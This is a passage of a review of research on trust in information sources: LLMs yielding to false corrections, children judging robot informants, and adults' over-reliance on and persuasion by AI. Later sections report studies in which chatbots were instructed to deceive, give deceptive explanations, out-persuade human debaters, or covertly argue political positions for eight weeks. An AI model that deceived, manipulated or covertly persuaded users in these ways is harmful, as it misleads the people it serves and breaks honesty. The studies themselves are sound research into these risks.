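Two GPT-6 models were best at telling valid corrections from false ones, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, and accepted false corrections at most 25% of the time. The three Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B accepted at least 96% of corrections, whether valid or false. Citing a textbook that the model couldn't consult made five models more likely to accept corrections and four worse at telling valid ones from false ones. More forceful wording made little difference.

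Basta and colleagues then tested the same models as customer-support agents, which were allowed to change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never broke this rule in 960 conversations each, and they still helped at least 98% of verified users. Llama was one of the five, although it had abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure. These results are much better than those of Robinson and colleagues. The support agents had a clear rule and a reliable message showing whether it applied, while the agents choosing a listing or a link had to judge the advice on its merits.

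Stating a motive can also make models more careful. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), models acting as auditors gave in to a challenge in 194 of 1,484 trials when it came with a neutral sentence. When the challenger hinted at a job or promotion instead, the models gave in 52 times.

Smaller models can be swayed by a source even when they are told it is useless. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters multiple-choice questions along with hints such as "my dog thinks the answer is (X)". If a source is right a share r of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by ln(3r/(1 − r)). A hint from a source that is right 25% of the time should therefore have no effect, and a hint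 from a worse source should make the suggested answer less likely. In the two models tested this way, hints from a source described as right 25% or even 0% of the time still made the suggested answer substantially more likely. Hints from an openly malicious source had a small effect in the same direction.

Instructions to be more careful often reduce trust in good and bad information alike. Basta and colleagues told Llama to change its answer only if the evidence still held up when it checked again. When users claimed to be experts, its acceptance of false corrections fell from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of valid ones also fell, from 99% to 38%. Pradhan and Goley likewise report that prompts to check statistics produced blanket scepticism, but their figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show a more selective effect. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the dissenting source and 1 means adopting its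 estimate, one such prompt reduced the weight the model gave to impossible statistics by 0.24 and to valid ones by only 0.05.

Checking is also not always worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) uses 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions about relying on, testing or helping an unreliable partner. The partners could make mistakes but weren't generally hostile, and the prompts gave the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, compared with 57% to 82% for the other six models.

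Many of the models' errors came from too much caution. In one kind of scenario, testing the partner wasn't worth the price in 32 cases, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce their expected losses by only 0.046.

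## Children's trust in robots, voice assistants and chatbots

Children now get information from machines as well as from people. They can judge a machine's accuracy much as they judge a person's, by whether it names familiar things correctly. Judging whether a machine means to help is harder, because a robot that plays back a script has no intentions of its own.

Some children see wishes and feelings in robots. *Young children treat robots as informants* (Breazeal, Harris and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier study in which most children who met Robovie, a robot acting as an aquarium guide, thought it could feel interested or sad. Other children may assume that a device can't wish them harm. A more sophisticated child would consider the motives of the people who built or control the machine rather than the machine's, because those people's motives matter.

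Children learn faster from a device if they assume that it can't mean harm. In the earlier example with four possible labels, a child with 0.6 priors gives a person's first label a 0.46 chance of being correct, and the next a 0.84 chance if the first was right. If the informant is a device and the child is certain that it is helpful, the chances are 0.70 and 0.89. The child will attribute a wrong label to ignorance, not deception. This assumption works well unless someone has programmed the device to mislead.

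Believing a machine's facts is also different from trusting it with a secret. In *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) call belief in a robot's facts competency trust. They call trusting it with a secret social trust, which they define as a belief that the robot will keep its word. Neither is quite a judgement of helpfulness. Several of the studies they count under competency trust asked children how helpful a robot was, and a low score could mean that the robot seemed either ignorant or unwilling to help.

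### Whether children track a robot's accuracy

Preschoolers notice when a robot gets the names of objects wrong. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes two experiments that Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman published that year. In the first, 60 three-year-olds watched videos of a woman sitting between two Nao robots, small humanoids with moving heads and limbs. One robot correctly named a hairbrush, a teddy bear and other familiar objects, and the other got every name wrong. The children then preferred to learn the names of unfamiliar objects from the accurate robot. This preference was stronger in children who believed the robots could think and make decisions.

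The second experiment replaced the robots with two faceless machines that looked a bit like plastic sea urchins. A hand pulled a string to make each one speak in the same robotic voice as before. The 47 three-year-olds in this experiment could tell which machine had been accurate, but they didn't consistently trust it over the other.

Brink and Wellman think that young children monitor the accuracy of machines that seem to have minds. That fits both results, but the faceless machines differed from the robots in other ways. For example, they didn't interact with the woman, and a child might reasonably doubt that a toy on a string is answering a question.

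A choice between two robots also doesn't show how much children trust either one. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, Li and Yow (2024) tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five in 2017 and 2018, giving each child a single informant, either a Nao robot or a human adult. The child watched the informant name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then heard the same informant name new ones. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, children took past accuracy into account with both kinds of informant, but the younger children trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot, while the older ones did not.

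The experiments with human informants showed that young children often keep believing someone who has made mistakes if nobody else is there to ask. The younger children in Li and Yow's study seem to have given people this benefit of the doubt but not robots, which is the opposite of trusting machines too much. They may have started out more confident that adults know what things are called than that robots do. That would be sensible, because nearly every adult they had met did know.

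In other experiments, children had to choose between a human and a robot. The New Daily (2023) describes one in which a woman misnamed familiar objects and a Nao robot named them correctly. Both then gave made-up names to unfamiliar objects, and five-year-olds tended to accept the robot's names. They did so again when the researchers replaced Nao with Cozmo, a small truck-shaped robot without human features.

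Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found a similar change with age when the informants didn't speak. Three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with accurate robots even when the robots gave little sign of having a mind.

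Young children sometimes favor robots over people. *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which children aged three to six chose whichever informant had been reliable, and chose the robot over the human when both had been. They also preferred the robot as a friend and as someone to tell secrets to. They may have favored the robot's answers partly because they liked it, and not because they thought it knew more.

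### When an accurate robot starts making mistakes

The informants in most of these experiments were consistently right or consistently wrong. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an accurate informant becomes inaccurate. By video call, 168 children aged four to seven played a word game with a partner, either a woman or a Nao robot. The researchers didn't tell the children that the partner's part was prerecorded.

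In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three names for a strange object. The child then picked a name, and the game immediately showed whether that name was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each wrong answer, some partners admitted a mistake, some admitted it and apologized, and some said, "ha ha I told you the wrong one." Each of the six groups had 28 children. A child who picked names at random would match the partner 33% of the time.

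| Round | Partner's record so far | Children who followed the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 61% with the woman, 62% with the robot |
| 6 | 4 right, 1 wrong | 57% to 68%, depending on the group |
| 7 | 4 right, 2 wrong | 7% with the woman who misled on purpose, 25% to 43% in the other groups |
| 8 | 4 right, 3 wrong | 11% with the woman who misled on purpose, 18% to 25% in the other groups |

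Children trusted an unfamiliar robot about as much as an unfamiliar woman before either had shown any knowledge. They also withdrew that trust quickly. Before round 8, their partner had been right in four of the seven rounds, still much better than guessing, so a child who went by the overall record would have kept following it. Most children instead reacted to the recent run of mistakes, and they were right to, because the partner's later answers were all wrong.

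Even so, most children in every group followed the partner in round 6, although the game had just shown them that its previous answer was wrong. Without that feedback, they would have had no reason to stop following it later.

The children also responded to what the partner seemed to intend. In round 7, they were less likely to follow a partner who had misled them on purpose than one who had made a mistake, with or without an apology. This is some of the best evidence that children consider a machine's helpfulness as well as its knowledge. A child who is sure that a partner is lying should avoid the name the partner suggests, and so choose that name less than 33% of the time. Children did this reliably only with the woman. But the groups were small and the difference between the woman and the robot was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that children find it harder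 to see a robot as a liar.

Older children trusted their partners less than younger children did, and less than the 168 adults who played the same game. They were especially wary of a robot that admitted a mistake without apologizing. An apology helped the robot more than it helped the woman. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children take a person's apology as mere politeness but a robot's as sincere. If so, a designer can make children more patient with a robot by adding one recorded sentence. In this game that patience was misplaced, since the apologetic robot got every remaining answer wrong. The researchers had not planned these age comparisons in advance, so the findings need to be replicated.

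Unlike Brink and Wellman, Flanagan and colleagues found no link between trusting the robot and believing that it could think or tell good from bad, but children who believed it knew the answers to many questions did trust it more. The children in this study were older, which may explain the difference. They could also see after every round whether the robot was right.

### Attention as a sign of knowledge

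Children may also trust a robot because it seems to be listening. Breazeal and colleagues introduced 17 children aged three to five to two DragonBots, furry robots whose speech and movements a hidden person controlled. One robot looked at whoever was speaking, while the other looked at the child when it spoke but otherwise in random directions. To keep the number of movements similar, the second robot repeated the first robot's actions from the previous session at random times.

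Each robot described its favorite animal, and the children learned about equally well from both. At least 88% could later pick out each robot's animal, and most remembered at least one fact about it, though none remembered the animals' names. The experimenter then produced another strange animal and asked the children which robot to ask about it. Fourteen of the 17 chose the attentive robot. The robots gave the animal different names. Eleven children accepted the attentive robot's name, three accepted the other robot's, and three accepted neither. The preference for asking the attentive robot was statistically significant, but the preference for believing it was just short of significance.

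The children didn't seem to like the attentive robot any more than the inattentive one. When they divided five stickers between the two, the attentive robot got 2.38 on average and the inattentive one got 2.44. Most children wanted to play with both robots again. Children can therefore trust one robot's facts more than another's without liking it more, at least when they are choosing between two appealing robots.

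Neither robot had shown that it knew more than the other. A person's attention may be a reasonable clue to whether their answer is right, because someone who isn't listening may answer the wrong question. But a machine can follow every word of a conversation and still be wrong about the animal. Designers can also add attentive behaviour without making a machine's answers better, just as a deceptive person can act friendly.

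### Going along with a group of robots

Children sometimes repeat a robot's answer even when they can see that it is wrong. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, adapted a 1950s experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. In Asch's experiment, several people working for the experimenter said which of three lines was the same length as another line, and then the participant answered. Participants went along with the group's wrong answers about a third of the time.

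Vollmer and colleagues seated three Nao robots round a table with the participant. The robots answered aloud in turn and sometimes looked at the participant afterwards. They gave the same wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds and the right answer in the other six. In the adult experiment, 20 people answered alone, 20 sat with three human confederates and 20 sat with the robots. In the child experiment, 21 children aged seven to nine answered alone and 22 sat with the robots.

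| Participants | Company | Effect on accuracy when the group was wrong | Mistakes that matched the group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Three people | Clearly lower than alone | 83% |
| Adults | Three robots | No detectable change | Not reported |
| Children | Three robots | Lower than alone | 74% |

In the rounds where the robots were right, the children did no worse than children working alone, so the robots were not simply distracting them. The mistakes that matched the robots' answers also point to the robots' influence, because each round had two wrong lines and unrelated mistakes would have matched only about half the time.

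The experiment is strong evidence that robots can influence what children say, but weaker evidence that they can influence what children believe. Asch's task measures conformity, and people can conform without changing their minds, as children did in the earlier bridge-building experiment. In this experiment, the children answered aloud in front of the robots and an adult. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the children may have been responding to the authority of the adult who brought in the robots.

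We also can't tell whether children follow robots more readily than they follow people, because the study didn't test children with human confederates. Comparing the children with the adults is difficult too, because a robot about 58 centimetres tall may seem like an equal to a child but not to an adult. Vollmer and colleagues raised the robots' seats for the adults to reduce this difference.

*Honest machines?* (2024), a review of research on children and technology, reports that preschoolers copy even obviously pointless actions when a Nao robot demonstrates them, and that they copy people in a very similar way. Flanagan and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which children imitated robots less than they imitated humans. The copying therefore looks more like a general willingness to learn from a demonstrator than a special susceptibility to machines.

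### Do mistakes make robots more trustworthy?

Stower and colleagues combined 20 studies of children and social robots, from a search that ended in January 2020. Most surprisingly, children had more competency trust in robots that made errors than in robots that didn't. The estimated effect was 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 3.20), which would be very large.

This estimate rests on only three measurements from two studies, and neither study obviously supports it. According to Stower and colleagues' summary, one found that a robot lost credibility when its hint in a game was wrong. The other, with 17 children, found no consistent difference between a reliable and an unreliable robot. When Stower and colleagues analysed competency trust and social trust together, the estimated effect of errors on competency trust fell to 0.20, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.83.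 They describe the original result as surprising and call for more research. The result is not good evidence that children ignore a robot's mistakes, let alone that they trust it more for making them.

The meta-analysis also left unclear whether children trust humanlike robots more. When the researchers analysed competency trust alone, humanlike features appeared to increase it slightly, but the effect was not significant. In the combined analysis, the same features significantly reduced trust. These findings are a weak guide for designing robot teachers because the direction of the effect changes with the statistical method.

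Small samples cause much of the problem. The studies of competency trust that compared separate groups had 40 children on average, which gave them about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the average size. A study would need 558 children in each group to raise that chance to 80%. Many experiments on robots are also small, so they may miss a real difference between a robot and a person.

### From scripted robots to chatbots

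These experiments may not show how children treat a modern chatbot. A hidden person controlled the robot in 13 of the 20 studies in the meta-analysis, and only two studies followed children over repeated sessions. In the naming experiments, the machine gave a few planned answers in a short session, whereas a chatbot can answer whatever a child asks, in fluent sentences, for months.

Some of the results may still carry over to chatbots and voice assistants. If children take attention as a sign of knowledge, a chatbot that responds to every detail of their questions could seem very knowledgeable. This is a guess, because the DragonBots showed attention with their heads and eyes, which a text chatbot doesn't have. Voice assistants such as Siri have no face either. Brink and Wellman's results suggest that three-year-olds might pay little attention to whether such a voice is accurate. Older children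 might not need a face, since five-year-olds followed a truck-shaped robot.

Flanagan and colleagues, citing research by Danovitch, Girouard-Hallam and others, warn that children and adults may consider search engines, voice assistants and language models more reliable than humans because these systems have access to more information. This would be a belief about the systems' knowledge, not their motives, and it could lead people to give less weight to the systems' mistakes.

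In the earlier model of epistemic trust, suppose a child is sure that a new robot means to help and expects it to know the answer 60% of the time. If that expectation carries the weight of only one observation, one wrong answer lowers it to 30%. But if the child expects a voice assistant to know the answer 95% of the time, and that expectation carries the weight of 20 observations, one wrong answer lowers it only to about 90%. This small change is right if the assistant really is that reliable, but if the expectation comes from the general reputation of computers, the child will need to see many mistakes to correct it.

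To track a source's accuracy, a child must also recognize its mistakes. In the naming experiments, children already knew what a hairbrush was, and in Flanagan and colleagues' game a buzzer sounded after each error. But children usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know. Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in 20 wrong, and a child knows enough to judge one answer in ten. If the two are unrelated, the child will meet a recognizable mistake on average only once in 200 answers, and has a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 100. The real rate could be lower, since a chatbot is less likely to be wrong about the simple things a child knows. So a child who is excellent at tracking accuracy could still trust the chatbot too much.

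Commercial motives are even harder for a child to notice. Vollmer, quoted in Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), asks what should happen if several robots in a store persuade someone to buy a product they would not otherwise have bought. In Flanagan and colleagues' game, the robot that misled children on purpose told them so after every wrong answer. A company that profits when its machine recommends a toy has no reason to disclose this, and everything the machine says about the toy may be true. To discount the advice, a child would have to know that a company is responsible for the machine and what that company gains. Children's ability to reject an inaccurate robot doesn't show that they can discount advice given for profit.

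Adults can make a machine's mistakes easier to see by having children first ask it about things they know well, such as their own school or a favorite game. Experiments would need to test whether spotting a chatbot's mistakes leads children to check more of its claims, as detectable falsehoods did in the 2024 study mentioned earlier. The extra checking would take time, and it would protect children more from a chatbot's errors than from its maker's motives.

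## Adults' trust in AI systems as sources of information

The adults who sat with three robots ignored the robots' wrong answers about the length of lines, but they could see the lines for themselves. People usually ask an AI system about things they don't already know, so they can follow wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance).

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system, but the answer doesn't show either error. Suppose three people each ask a system 100 two-choice questions, and it answers 75 of them correctly. All three follow its advice 75 times and rate their trust in it at 5 out of 7.

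| Person | Trust rating | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 75 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 100% |
| Eli | 5 | 60 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 70% |
| Fay | 5 | 50 of 75 | 25 of 25 | 50% |

Making Fay warier in general would not help her. Suppose a system answers two-option questions correctly a share p of the time. If a person follows both its right and its wrong advice x percentage points less often, the person's accuracy changes by x × (1 − 2p) percentage points. At p = 0.75, following advice 10 points less often lowers accuracy by 5 points. General wariness helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time, or if following bad advice does much more harm than missing good advice.

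### Judging the price of a used car

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured how often people reject correct AI advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, and gave them AI advice that was correct for 75% of the cars in the pool. Participants who saw only the system's overall verdict followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the incorrect advice. Their decisions were right 61.8% of the time, so they would have done better by following every recommendation. Across the whole study, participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of decisions and followed incorrect advice in about 15%.

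To help people, the researchers added written explanations and showed separately what the system concluded from the photos and from the car's specifications. People who got both kinds of help followed 77.4% of the right advice and 64.6% of the wrong advice. Their accuracy rose to 66.9%, but only because they followed the advice more often and most of it was right, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad.

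The separate conclusions had an effect mainly when they agreed, which people took as a sign that the overall verdict was correct. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Agreement between two sources is often good evidence outside the experiment, but both of these conclusions came from the same AI model, which could easily make the same mistake twice.

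### What people think a model knows

People can misjudge how accurate a model is overall, or which of its answers are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) study both problems in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Steyvers, quoted by UC Irvine (2025), uses the term "calibration gap" for the difference between what models know and what people think they know. The discrimination gap concerns how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

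One study found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a user is 90% sure of every answer. Telling the user how accurate the model is would correct the overconfidence, but the user still wouldn't know which answers to doubt.

A model can explain false claims as well as true ones, so its explanations are not a reliable way to tell whether it is right. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared honest explanations with deceptive ones. An early version, summarized in beSpacific's *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, drew on 23,840 observations from 1,192 people. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than the honest ones did. They were less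 effective when their logic was invalid, because people found them less credible. Checking an explanation's logic could therefore help people catch bad reasoning, but it would not reveal a false premise if the reasoning from it was valid.

### Advisers that have already been wrong

In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, a robot guided people in an ordinary task before Paul Robinette and colleagues set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot in the apparent emergency, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Since everyone followed the robot, the experiment can't show whether its earlier failure weakened anyone's trust. Some participants may have followed it because they assumed that a university wouldn't put a broken robot in charge of an evacuation.

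In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for accepting an AI system's answer uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself. They tested this with problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have tempting wrong answers (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). The 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland, quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. People surrendered more often if they trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or enjoyed thinking hard less.

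*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people learn from a chatbot's track record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the third experiment, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four discussions with some participants and for the wrong answer in all four with others.

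The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Some of the 420 students had learned the correct answer after each earlier question, and some had received one-line hints instead of conversations. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

| Adviser's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
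|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference to whether it swayed people. With feedback, people learned to resist the chatbot that had always been wrong, but two-thirds of them let the other chatbot persuade them to abandon a correct answer. Someone could build up that trust and then use it to deceive people.

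Those students had been very sure of their answers to the first four questions but got two wrong, while the chatbot got all four right. On that evidence, it made sense for them to trust the chatbot over their own confidence.

The first experiment, with 123 students, ended with a question they were unsure about. Even after feedback on four wrong answers from the chatbot, 61% adopted its next answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% of unsure people would have switched by chance, so the chatbot's influence explains only part of the 61%.

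These students had noticed that the chatbot was often wrong, but they couldn't tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest error 5.7 as an explanation and deliberate deception 5.9. The cause matters because reversing an adviser's answers works if the adviser consistently lies, but not if the adviser doesn't know the answers.

People had some ability to recognize the truth. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, before the chatbot had a track record, it persuaded people who disagreed with it 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. The third experiment found no reliable difference at that stage, so this ability is a weak defence against being misled.

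The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. People adopted the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human advisers' answer 65% of the time. A perfect record also increased the chatbot's influence much more than the humans'. On the last question, 90% of people adopted the chatbot's answer if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the subject, so the comparison doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot to an expert.

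### When the aim is to persuade

A company or campaign can also instruct a model to change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

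The AI models moved opinion by about 13 percentage points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Random members of the public moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Further coaching, in which they practised against the AI, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

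The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction changed both length and speed, so it is unclear which mattered more.

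Participants were poor at noticing false claims, and few people could check 37 claims in 14 minutes. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the partner had lied or made things up.

The researchers also tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

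These effects faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Other experiments find that models can persuade when someone directs them to. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that discussing a policy with a model moved voters 3.5 points towards the model's position, but it detected no effect when the same models were not steered.

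### Persuasion in everyday use

In all of these experiments, the conversation was about the topic on which the researchers measured opinions, whereas ordinary users choose their own topics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some voters' chatbots covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

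| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The covert effect was small partly because people rarely encountered the argument. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. But even for people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

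Timing may account for some of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had encountered the argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. These people differed from the rest in what they chose to discuss, so the comparison is only suggestive.

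The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it, but on average trusted it about as much as other participants did. An operator whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully would probably persuade more people but also be easier to catch. The study tested only one policy and a deliberately restrained chatbot, so it doesn't set an upper limit on covert persuasion.

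### Does knowing the motive protect people?

People can recognize that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still be persuaded. In Velez and colleagues' study, the views of people who had the open conversation shifted even though they rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than people who chatted about autumn did.

Warning people before the conversation does more. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political views by about 48%, a modest reduction of roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made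 no detectable difference, perhaps because that became obvious as soon as the conversation began.

The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI, and Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that it protected people specifically against political persuasion. But an unchanged trust score can't show whether people would still accept good advice, as Dana, Eli and Fay's identical ratings illustrate. The experiments didn't test this, because every model was set up to shift opinions on contested issues.

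Another experiment shows that suspicion can also block accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to be persuasive but truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored the political party they opposed, and saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's leaders.

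This warning reduced the change in people's views by 28%. The share who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who had seen the warning wrote more and argued more, so they were putting more effort into resisting a correction, not just ignoring the chatbot.

A milder notice that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand's general warning may have worked better because it mentioned deliberate persuasion instead of accidental bias, but the two experiments also differed in their topics and in the models' tasks.

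Telling people that AI wrote a message, but not who wanted it written or why, seems to have very little effect. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels didn't change how persuasive policy messages were, even though most participants believed the labels.

### Other remedies and their costs

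A useful remedy would reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance by as much. Stating uncertainty can do this if the model expresses more of it about answers that are more likely to be wrong. According to UC Irvine, Steyvers says developers can train models to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty and better distinguish fact from fiction. This depends on the model's stated confidence being honest, since a system built to mislead could sound most certain when it was wrong.

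In a review of earlier research, Mishra and colleagues report that people rely less on an AI system when a second opinion disagrees with it, whether or not the system is right. By contrast, inconsistencies within a single explanation have made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. This fits Danry and colleagues' finding about invalid logic, since in both cases people could see a specific flaw in the advice.

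Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own answer first, which gives them something to compare with the system's. This approach, called cognitive forcing, reduces over-reliance but takes more effort, according to the same review. But the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had all committed to their own answers beforehand, and many still gave up correct ones. Thinking first may therefore help most when people would otherwise not have thought about the question.

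Payment and feedback can encourage people to keep checking AI advice. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 participants, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The incentives also improved performance when the AI was accurate, so the extra checking doesn't seem to have made people reject much good advice. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which helped. Outside a laboratory, people may wait years to learn whether financial or career advice was good.

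Links to sources let people check an AI system's claims right away. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that whether people can verify a claim predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation. But links take time to open, and they don't protect people from answers that are true but leave out important facts.

Disclosing sponsorship tells users directly about the motive behind a recommendation. People in the earlier credit card experiments took the adviser's bonus into account, but they knew exactly who would be paid and how much. A chatbot user who sees only that an answer is "sponsored" knows much less, and one who therefore rejects every sponsored recommendation will sometimes reject the best product.
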